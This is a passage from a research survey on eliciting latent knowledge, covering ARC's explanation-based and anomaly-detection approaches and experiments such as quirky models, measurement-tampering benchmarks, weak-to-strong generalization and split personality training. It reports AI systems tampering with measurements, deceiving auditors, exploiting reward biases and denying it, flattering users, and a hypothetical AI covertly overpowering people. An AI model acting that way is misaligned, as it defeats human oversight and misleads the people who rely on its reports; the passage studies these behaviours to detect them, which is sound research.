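Suppose the odds of H start at one to a million, people have 30 independent expectations, and a random reporter would meet each with probability ½. If the translator meets all 30 because of the predictor's structure, the likelihood ratio is about 2³⁰, or a billion, and the odds rise to about 1,000 to 1. The simulator also meets all 30, but partly because a search chose its answers to meet them. Its answers would be consistent whether or not H were true, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the odds stay at one to a million.

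A reporter that reads the human's belief off the predictor would be harder to detect. It doesn't search for a consistent story itself, and facts about the predictor explain why its answers are consistent, so it could pass a test that favors this kind of explanation. The probability test could still detect it, but only if the explanation also covered how the predictor computes the human's belief, including the human's own search for a consistent story.

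### ARC's work on explanations

After the 2021 report, the Alignment Research Center's main approach to ELK was a proposal to locate structure inside a model by searching for the reason for particular correlations in the model's output. It worked through an example with gliders in the Game of Life. A related proposal, *mechanistic anomaly detection*, may avoid translation. Researchers would find the explanation for the safe-looking pictures in training, then check whether the same explanation accounts for a new picture. If it doesn't, they would treat the plan as suspect, without needing to find the diamond in the predictor's model.

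Ramana Kumar objected that this approach is unfalsifiable. A counterexample would be a scene where the predictor knows the diamond is unsafe but the usual explanation for a safe-looking picture still applies. Kumar argued that the usual explanation can't apply if the predictor knows the diamond is unsafe. The approach then seems merely to define knowing something as having a mechanistic explanation that starts from it.

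A definition can still be useful if it picks out the right scenes, but whether it does depends on which explanation one uses. "The camera shows a diamond because D or T is true" accounts for the theft as well as every training scene. "The camera shows a diamond because D is true" accounts only for the training scenes, so the theft would stand out. An even narrower explanation that included the lighting on the training days would raise an alarm whenever somebody changed a bulb. The method therefore needs a way to choose how specific an explanation should be, which is much the same problem as choosing between the four maps.

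Finding explanations has been hard. The Alignment Research Center offered $5,000 for a solution to either of two matrix completion problems from its research. It closed the contest after receiving some useful submissions but no complete solution. By 2024 it described its focus as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability and formal verification, and it has since turned to the more measurable goal of estimating what a network does from its weights.

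The usual way to estimate how often a network does something is to run it on n random inputs and count. If the true rate is p, the average squared error is p(1 − p)/n. For behaviour that occurs once in a million inputs, about 99% of attempts with 10,000 inputs will find no instance. Jacob Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* describes methods that examine the network's internals and do better than this kind of sampling. ARC now conjectures that such a method can always do at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation, if it receives enough advice about the network's structure. ARC calls this the *matching sampling principle*. According to a summary of ARC's *Competing with sampling*, the explanations these methods use may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people.

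According to PulseAugur's *ARC details AI alignment research pipeline using mechanistic estimators*, the advice would come from monitoring the network as it trains. This resembles the idea of following the predictor's concepts from when they first appear, except that an algorithm would use the results and nobody would need to read them.

The Alignment Research Center has so far reported fairly general methods that compete with sampling on quantities that can be written as averages of random products. It has also started a public contest to improve its estimates for small networks with random weights. These networks are untrained, so they contain no representation of a diamond for a reporter to find.

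In 2026 Christiano returned to ARC as executive director and set out its plan in *Returning to ARC*. ARC would explain a network's behaviour in training, use the explanation to predict how the network will generalize, and define a better loss from those predictions. The plan assumes that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks very likely, and that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, which Christiano gives less than even odds. For now, the only known way to find out how often GPT-5.6 solves simple random mathematics problems is to run it and count. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete.

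In a footnote to *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says he still believes the original idea, that explanations will help to define a loss in terms of the causes of what people observe. Telling a real diamond from a picture of one requires such a loss. But ARC hasn't spent much time on this recently, because it expects the main obstacle to be finding explanations at all.

### What a correct translation leaves out

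Even a perfect translator has to omit anything the human's model can't represent, such as which bacteria are making Alice sick. If people also lacked the concept of being sick, even her coughing would look like random noise. Some cases also don't clearly fit any of the available answers. If Alice carries a few unusual bacteria that won't make her ill, the translator may have to choose between "sick" and "not sick", even though explaining the situation would be better. Christiano took this as a hint that mapping everything into the human's model might be the wrong goal.

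In a more serious case, an AI builds tiny machines that could easily overpower people and that already steer events through computers made of more such machines. The human's model contains nothing like these machines, so people appear to be in control after translation.

Christiano at first expected this to be a severe problem, but came to think it was probably tolerable. People can learn about the machines later, as long as they stay safe, think well and have an AI that keeps their options open in the meantime. To corrupt their thinking, the machines must also have effects that people can describe. Suppose the machines nudge events in the brain that people regard as random, so that people eventually choose to make more paperclips. If a million such events should split evenly but 50.5% favour paperclips, the excess is 5,000, ten times the standard deviation of 500. People could detect that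 without knowing what a tiny machine is.

This requires someone to know which events to count and what they lead to. The AI might look only a few weeks ahead, while the harm takes decades to appear. Christiano replies that an AI able to cause or prevent such harm must be reasoning about the long term in some form, and that people could ask it for its conclusions. If the computers built from tiny machines do that reasoning, people would have to elicit the knowledge from those computers instead. This argument doesn't cover harm that no system foresees.

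Christiano and colleagues accept that narrow elicitation can't distinguish noise from a clever plan that works for reasons people don't understand. They would accept "chance" as the explanation if someone asked Bob for a random number and tiny machines made him say 7. But if the machines made him say that Paris is the capital of France, it would be wrong to answer that he learned it in school, because people do have a model of how Bob remembers facts.

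To deal with manipulation, Christiano and colleagues propose comparing possible futures. Suppose a person watches a ten-second advertisement chosen by a brilliant marketer and, five years later, decides to devote their life to paperclips. Nothing along the way looks wrong to them. But they would have rejected paperclips after watching almost any other advertisement, so the AI can discount this unusual future without anyone knowing how the advertisement worked. The comparison can fail when the normal case is the exception. If most possible atmospheres would slowly drive people mad, the AI would discount the only future in which people stay sane. Christiano and colleagues would therefore give more weight to conditions similar to those people are adapted to. They also doubt whether an AI that can answer ordinary questions could answer all the counterfactual questions the comparison requires.

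Jade is a case against relying on consequences that people can describe. In 1763, nobody knew that the word "jade" covered two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose the vault holds a lump of jadeite, and the AI's plan changes it into nephrite. Suppose also that people's welfare will turn out to depend on jadeite. "The jade is still in the vault" is then a correct translation, and the question seemed clear to the person who asked it. People may discover the difference later, as Christiano expects, but by then it may be too late to undo the change.

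A reporter could warn people when its answer depends on distinctions they haven't yet made. It would check the answer under each way they might refine the concept, such as "jade means jadeite", "jade means nephrite" and "jade means either", and warn them if the answers differ. But the answers differ even for a lump the plan leaves untouched, so the reporter would instead have to check whether the plan changes the answer under any of these meanings. The further the predictor's knowledge extends beyond human science, the more often such warnings would appear. People would then have to trust plans they can't evaluate, or lose much of the AI's benefit by restricting it to plans they can.

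The reporter also can't just adopt the refined concepts. Suppose people call both water and moonshine "water", and a thief replaces a bottle of moonshine in the vault with a bottle of real water. A reporter that has refined the word to mean H₂O will say the vault contains a bottle of water. That is true in the reporter's vocabulary, but the owner will think nobody has touched the moonshine.

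## Which map trained models learn

Friedl and colleagues' theorems show that training on human answers may produce a simulator, but not how often it does. Experiments on trained models can help answer that question, but only if they include scenes that fool people and the researchers know what really happened in them. The two maps agree on all other scenes.

### Designing the test

Researchers can construct such scenes. They decide what is true, choose a stand-in for the human that makes a known mistake, and train a readout on cases where the stand-in is right. (A *readout* is anything that extracts answers from a model, from a small probe on its activations to a fine-tuned copy of the whole model.) They then test the readout on cases where the stand-in is wrong to see whether its answers match the truth or the stand-in's mistake.

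One kind of disagreement isn't enough to identify the right map. In the small vault, four maps for D_H fit training scenes that have no screen. Hidden thefts rule out "D or T" and "exactly one of D and T", because both still report a diamond after it has gone. They don't rule out "D and not T", which is right about thefts only because it reports no diamond whenever there is a screen. To exclude that map, the test also needs scenes where a real diamond sits safely behind a screen.

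A readout may fail because the model doesn't contain the fact. To check this, researchers can train another readout on the true answers to the hard cases, which shows how much can be extracted. A readout may also succeed by computing the answer itself instead of finding it in the model, as Sutter and colleagues' maps did on networks with random weights. A readout should therefore either be simple or fail on an untrained network.

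Even a readout that passes all these checks may be simulating somebody. A judge who knew about the planted mistake, as the experimenters do, would be right in every test case, and so would a readout that predicted this judge. A test with known answers can therefore show that the readout isn't simulating anyone who would miss the planted mistake, but it can't rule out simulation of someone as well informed as the experimenters.

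### Language models with a planted mistake

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a particular mistake when it contained the name Bob. They fine-tuned eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of twelve sets of yes-or-no questions, which gave 96 "quirky" models.

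The readout was a linear probe on the activations of a single layer. Mallen and colleagues trained it on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt, and tested it on the hardest quarter, with Bob in the prompt. They measured the results by AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

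For comparison, a probe trained on Bob's labels scored 0.53 on the hard questions, and a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The best probe in the main test scored 0.79, which is about 75% of the way from the first figure to the second. When the test questions were no harder than the training ones, the best probe recovered 89% of the gap. Its success depended on the subject:

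| Question | Bob's rule | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Is this city in the northern hemisphere? | Yes if it is east of Greenwich | 92% |
| Is this review positive? | Yes if it contains a word from a list of 2,000 positive words | 92% |
| Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Depends on whether the second contains a word such as "not" | 86% |
| Is this sum correct? | Yes if the first digit is one too high | 81% |
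| Is this answer to a science question correct? | Yes if it appears in the accompanying text | 40% |

These probes mostly tracked the truth, but Bob's mistaken rule was a weak alternative because it gets some of the training questions wrong. For example, Bob's rule accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high, which Alice rejects, so a probe that applied his rule would have done badly in training. Mallen and colleagues point out that a probe could instead have fit the training data by predicting what the model was about to answer, since the model answers correctly whenever Alice is in the prompt. The experiment therefore tests whether a probe can find the truth when the model is about to give a different answer. ARC's simulator is harder to exclude because it fits every training answer without depending on the model's output.

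Probes on the middle layers kept tracking the truth, while those on later layers sometimes switched to tracking the answer the model was about to give. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer whose probe did nearly as well as the best one on the training distribution. This resembles ARC's suggestion to read the predictor early, before it has computed what the human will see.

Mallen and colleagues also tried the reverse experiment. Probes trained on Bob's labels, with Bob in the prompt, tended to keep giving Bob's answers when the prompt named Alice. So a model can represent the correct answer and a character's wrong answer at the same time, and a probe can find either one. This matters for reporters that read a person's belief off the predictor instead of simulating the person.

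Because Alice is always right, the successful probes might also have been reading "what Alice would say", which matches the truth in every test. The design therefore can't distinguish a translator from a simulator of a perfectly informed Alice.

Two other probes relied on structure in the activations and used correct answers only to decide which end of the scale meant "true". One of them, *contrast-consistent search*, looks for a direction along which a statement and its negation get probabilities that add up to one. These probes rarely followed the model's output, but each recovered only 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions. When trained on all the questions, including Bob's, they recovered 15% and 36%. Consistency alone was a poor guide to the truth once the data included systematic mistakes. Contrast-consistent search was also sensitive to wording. On Mistral 7B, it recovered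 67% of the gap with one prompt format and none with a mixture of formats, while the best supervised probe fell only from 87% to 83%.

*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) repeated the experiment on Mamba, a language model with a recurrent design instead of the usual transformer. Probes trained on Alice's easy questions again did well on Bob's hard ones, with AUROC above 0.7.

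Anomaly detection with these models has been less reliable. Mallen and colleagues trained detectors on Alice's easy questions and used them to flag Bob's answers as unusual, with an AUROC of up to 0.95. But every trusted prompt contained the word "Alice", so a detector could succeed by picking up the change of name. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) used 16 names for each role and tested the detectors on names that weren't in the trusted set. Detection got worse or stayed the same in every subject except modular addition. One detector averaged 0.94 on Mistral 7B but 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B, and no detector worked across all models and tasks.

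On Llama, that detector scored 0.81 on questions where the two roles gave the same answer and 0.77 where they gave different answers. It was detecting which role the model was playing, whether or not the answer was wrong. The truth probes don't have this weakness, because a name that appears in every training prompt can't help a probe separate true statements from false ones.

### Diamonds and faked measurements

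*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) came closer to ARC's original problem by turning the vault into short Python programs. The vault is a list that initially contains a diamond. A protector and a robber each run code, and then the program prints three measurements of the vault's contents: the greatest shine, the greatest hardness, and a description that should include the word "Diamond". For example, the robber might leave a rock as hard as a diamond, and the protector might replace the function that measures shine.

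A model with 350 million parameters learned to predict the measurements. The researchers could train a readout on 5,000 trusted programs, in which the measurements never falsely indicated a diamond, and 20,000 untrusted ones, for which they withheld the truth. In 10% of the untrusted programs, all three measurements falsely indicated a diamond.

Each readout's score was how often it rated a real diamond above a fake one. The measurements were all positive for both real and fake diamonds, so a readout that reported only the measurements would score 0.5, and one that reported the truth would score 1.

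The most successful method relied on tampering that fooled only some of the measurements. If one measurement shows a diamond and another doesn't, people can tell that something has interfered without knowing what happened. Roger and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish programs with inconsistent measurements from trusted programs, in the hope that it would also recognise tampering that fooled all three measurements. It scored 0.93. A probe that distinguished trusted successes from untrusted ones scored 0.91. With a cutoff meant to let through 5% of the fakes, the two probes let through 3.8% and 3.5% respectively. A probe trained on the true labels did better than either, although Roger and colleagues describe the gap as small in one passage and large in another.

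These scores are good evidence that the probes don't simply rely on the measurements, but they don't establish that the probes detect the diamond. Roger and colleagues excluded from the evaluation any program in which the diamond was still there but at least one measurement would have been positive even without it, as in the case of the real diamond behind the screen. They did so because either a diamond detector or a tampering detector would remove an AI's incentive to tamper. Without these programs, though, the test can't distinguish D from "D and not T", and the best method explicitly looked for tampering.

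The model may not have represented a diamond. Roger and colleagues wrote the robber's and protector's actions from 105 templates, which may have left recognisable patterns in the programs. When they replaced Python's keywords and other common words with arbitrary letters, the model still predicted the measurements almost as well, and the readouts scored similarly. They take this as a hint that the model mostly used patterns that had little to do with understanding code.

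Their second dataset gives a clearer example of a readout going wrong. GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI that must make a certain profit but may deceive the auditor instead. The measurements were GPT-4's predictions of what the auditor would conclude from the bank's website, a call to the bank and the transaction records. The "truth" was GPT-4's answer to whether the money was really in the account.

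A probe trained on the true labels was almost perfect, so the information was in the model. But some readouts trained on simple, trusted stories scored well below 0.5, so they rated fake profits above real ones. Something that distinguished the two kinds of story in easy cases indicated the wrong answer in hard ones. The probe for evidence of tampering did much better than these readouts, but worse than the probe trained on true labels.

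In one variation, the researchers added text saying whether the auditor's checks would disagree and whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering, which broke the tampering probe. Roger and colleagues suggest that the probe may have learned to predict whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering instead of whether there was tampering. The first is what a simulator would predict, and the two answers differ whenever tampering succeeds. Fine-tuning the whole model instead of a probe brought some scores back up to between 0.90 and 0.95.

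This dataset used GPT-4's judgement as the ground truth, so it could not show that any readout went beyond a well-informed judge. Results on the two remaining datasets were less encouraging. In one, the task was to identify which of several instructions had caused a change to a text, and the best method beat the simple baselines but scored far below the ceiling. In the other, the task was to detect incorrect programs that passed all their tests, and no method clearly beat the baselines.

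In a later paper, *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) train a model to learn several concepts that all fit the trusted data but disagree on new, unlabelled cases. The method was competitive on the measurement-tampering benchmark without using the untrusted measurements. In the vault, it might produce both "D" and "D or T" as candidates. That would show people that they had a choice, but they would still need a reason to pick D.

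### Learning from a weaker judge

In the experiments so far, the readout was trained on correct answers. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues studied training on answers that contain mistakes. A small language model stood in for the human and labelled the training questions. The researchers then fine-tuned a larger model on these labels and compared its answers with the correct ones. The readout was the whole larger model, which saw the same questions as the small model.

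The students consistently did better than their teachers, even though copying the teacher perfectly would have fit the labels best. When GPT-4 learned from a GPT-2-level model's labels, with an extra loss term that encouraged it to be confident in its own answers, it came close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks. It still did worse than GPT-4 trained on correct labels, so it had learned some of its teacher's mistakes.

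Which mistakes a student copies may depend on how simple they are. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* highlights another finding by Burns and colleagues: students recovered more of the truth after some unlabelled training on related material. This suggests that students correct their teacher when the right concept is already prominent in them, and so easier to learn than the teacher's errors. They are more likely to copy a systematic error that follows a simple rule, such as agreeing with the user.

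The design can't distinguish knowing the truth from predicting a more competent judge. GPT-4 had read a lot of text by people who could answer these questions, so answering as a competent person would leads to the same improvement. *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* argues that the vault problem is one instance of learning from a weaker judge, and more likely to be solvable than the general problem. This might be partly because failed tampering leaves evidence, which an ordinary mistaken label doesn't.

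*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* tries to remove the systematic errors by telling the model how reliable each judge is. In its more relevant experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model has to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem is correct. If the user is wrong, the model earns 1 point for saying so and s points for agreeing, where s is the judge's suggestibility. The prompt stated the value of s, which ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 in training and was zero in the test.

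Models trained this way accepted wrong answers 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% for models that never saw the value and 47.6% for models that saw random values. Accuracy rose from 51.5% without the value to 73.8% with it. The 21.6% is an average over nine training runs. Six of them learned to use the value, and the other three accepted wrong answers as often as before.

The apparent step from fallible judges to an ideal one was small because of the rewards. Whenever s was below 1, rejecting a wrong answer scored higher than accepting it. If the values of s were evenly spread, that was true of about half the training problems. The model therefore saw many problems where the truth scored best, and a label identified them. For models without the label, accepting and rejecting a wrong answer each scored about 1 point on average, so it's not surprising that they kept agreeing. The experiment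 shows that a model can learn when a judge rewards the truth. It doesn't test whether the model would be truthful about something that every judge in training got wrong, and it can't rule out that the model simulates a better judge, because the model was prompted to do that.

In a second experiment, models were trained on politically slanted articles labelled with their slant, then asked for unbiased articles. They gave even-handed responses 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% for models trained without the labels and 82.0% for the original model before this training. This result has little bearing on the choice between the two maps, because even-handedness isn't a hidden fact about the world.

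### A reviewer inside the model

If an outsider could have written all the training answers, a readout may learn to simulate that outsider. Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, tried to prevent this by using information an outside reviewer wouldn't have. They gave a model the same task under two sets of instructions, one neutral and one likely to cause bad behaviour. For example, the second might tell the model not to upset a user who wants feedback on an essay. Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw both sets of instructions and both responses, so it could tell what difference the instructions had made. It then wrote a review of one response as if it were the model explaining itself, ending with a pass or fail verdict.

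The readout is an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that researchers switch on after the model has responded. The model then reviews its response and can use its internal activations as well as the text. Dietz and colleagues collected 28,321 training examples across several models, covering eleven kinds of misbehaviour.

They tested it on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented biases in its reward system and to deny doing so. One of these biases favours responses that needlessly give countries' populations in brackets. An outsider wouldn't know this was a bias. Half of the test responses exploited one of the biases.

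| Reviewer | Biased responses caught | Clean responses passed |
|---|---|---|
| The biased model, without the adapter | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, reading the text | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| Adapter trained on the ordinary model's responses | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| Adapter trained on the biased model's responses, without related topics | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| The first adapter, reading unaltered activations | 78.0% | 91.5% |
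| The second adapter, reading unaltered activations | 96.6% | 78.0% |

This is strong evidence that the adapter revealed something the model had learned to hide. None of the training reviews mentioned the invented biases, but the adapter's reviews often described them correctly. But each version had only one training run, and the figures are for the best-performing of several review prompts.

The comparison with ordinary Llama overstates how much of the difference came from looking inside the model. Ordinary Llama wasn't trained as a reviewer, so some of the difference may come from that training. A better comparison would be with ordinary Llama reviewing the biased model's responses after the same kind of adapter had been trained on it.

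The adapter also didn't need to read why the model had written a response. The biased model has information about its biases from training, so the adapter could have recognised one in the text, just as an outsider with a list of them could. When Dietz and colleagues switched on the adapter in an empty conversation, it often listed biases with no response to review. The test therefore rules out that the adapter simulates a reviewer who has only the text, but not one who also knows what the model learned in training. The adapters also did worse when they had to use the activations that had produced the response (last two rows). In the more successful versions, the adapter was active while the model reread the whole conversation, which changed those activations.

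Dietz and colleagues made a rough estimate of how much the adapter relies on the model's own reasoning. They trained an adapter for Gemma 3 12B on Gemma's responses, then swapped the instructions shown with the responses, pairing biased instructions with unbiased responses and vice versa. Accuracy fell by 9.2 percentage points. When they repeated this with responses from Qwen3 14B, for which Gemma couldn't have any memory of its own reasoning, accuracy fell by 4.5 points. They attribute the other 4.7 points to Gemma's knowledge of its reasoning, which would make that knowledge about as important as surface cues, but they acknowledge that other differences may contribute.

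The adapter did poorly at detecting invented statistics unless it had trained on them specifically. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may make up a number without representing it as false. If so, a translator has no hidden fact to report, and a better readout wouldn't help.

Other researchers train a separate model to answer ordinary-language questions about activations, as in LatentQA and Karvonen and colleagues' activation oracles. They can ask it about many more things than a single probe can detect. But if a reader of the text could have worked out all the answers used in training, the separate model may learn to give a reader's conclusions.

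### Planted mistakes and human ones

Each of Bob's rules fits in a sentence, and a single name in the prompt signals when to apply them. Even so, models didn't always learn them. Johnston and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B had begun to overfit before it learned the planted mistakes about science questions, hemispheres and authors. Real people's errors should be harder to copy, because they depend on what people know, what they notice and how tired they are.

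*"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) gives some evidence of this. It compares Gemini models acting as pupils with 2,359 real Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6, who gave more than 71,000 answers to reading comprehension questions. The simulated pupils got almost everything right and showed none of the real pupils' variation. The more capable of two Gemini models was even less realistic.

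This is mildly encouraging, because simulating human judgement helps a reporter less if it can't reproduce human errors. But these models were only instructed to act like pupils, while a reporter trained on human answers would get direct feedback whenever it failed to copy an error. The simulation also became more realistic when the model could extract only a few statements from each text and had to answer from those alone. A model may therefore learn to simulate people realistically if its training rewards it for doing so. A reporter can also fail even if it can't imitate careless mistakes, since the person watching the vault reasons correctly from a misleading picture.

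The experiments also make truthful answers unrealistically easy to find, because people know the right answers to nearly all the questions and language models have read many of those answers. Roger and colleagues expect truthful answers to be harder to find in the cases that matter most, because nobody has written down correct answers that require superhuman understanding. In those cases, simply asking a model whether there is a diamond would probably elicit what people think.

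Researchers could avoid this by using a system trained on no human writing, such as a program that learned Go only by playing against itself. They could train a readout on questions about simple positions, which amateurs answer correctly, then test it on positions that even professionals misjudge but exhaustive analysis can settle. If the readout were too simple to analyse the game itself and still got those positions right, it couldn't be copying the amateurs whose answers it was trained on, or stronger professionals.
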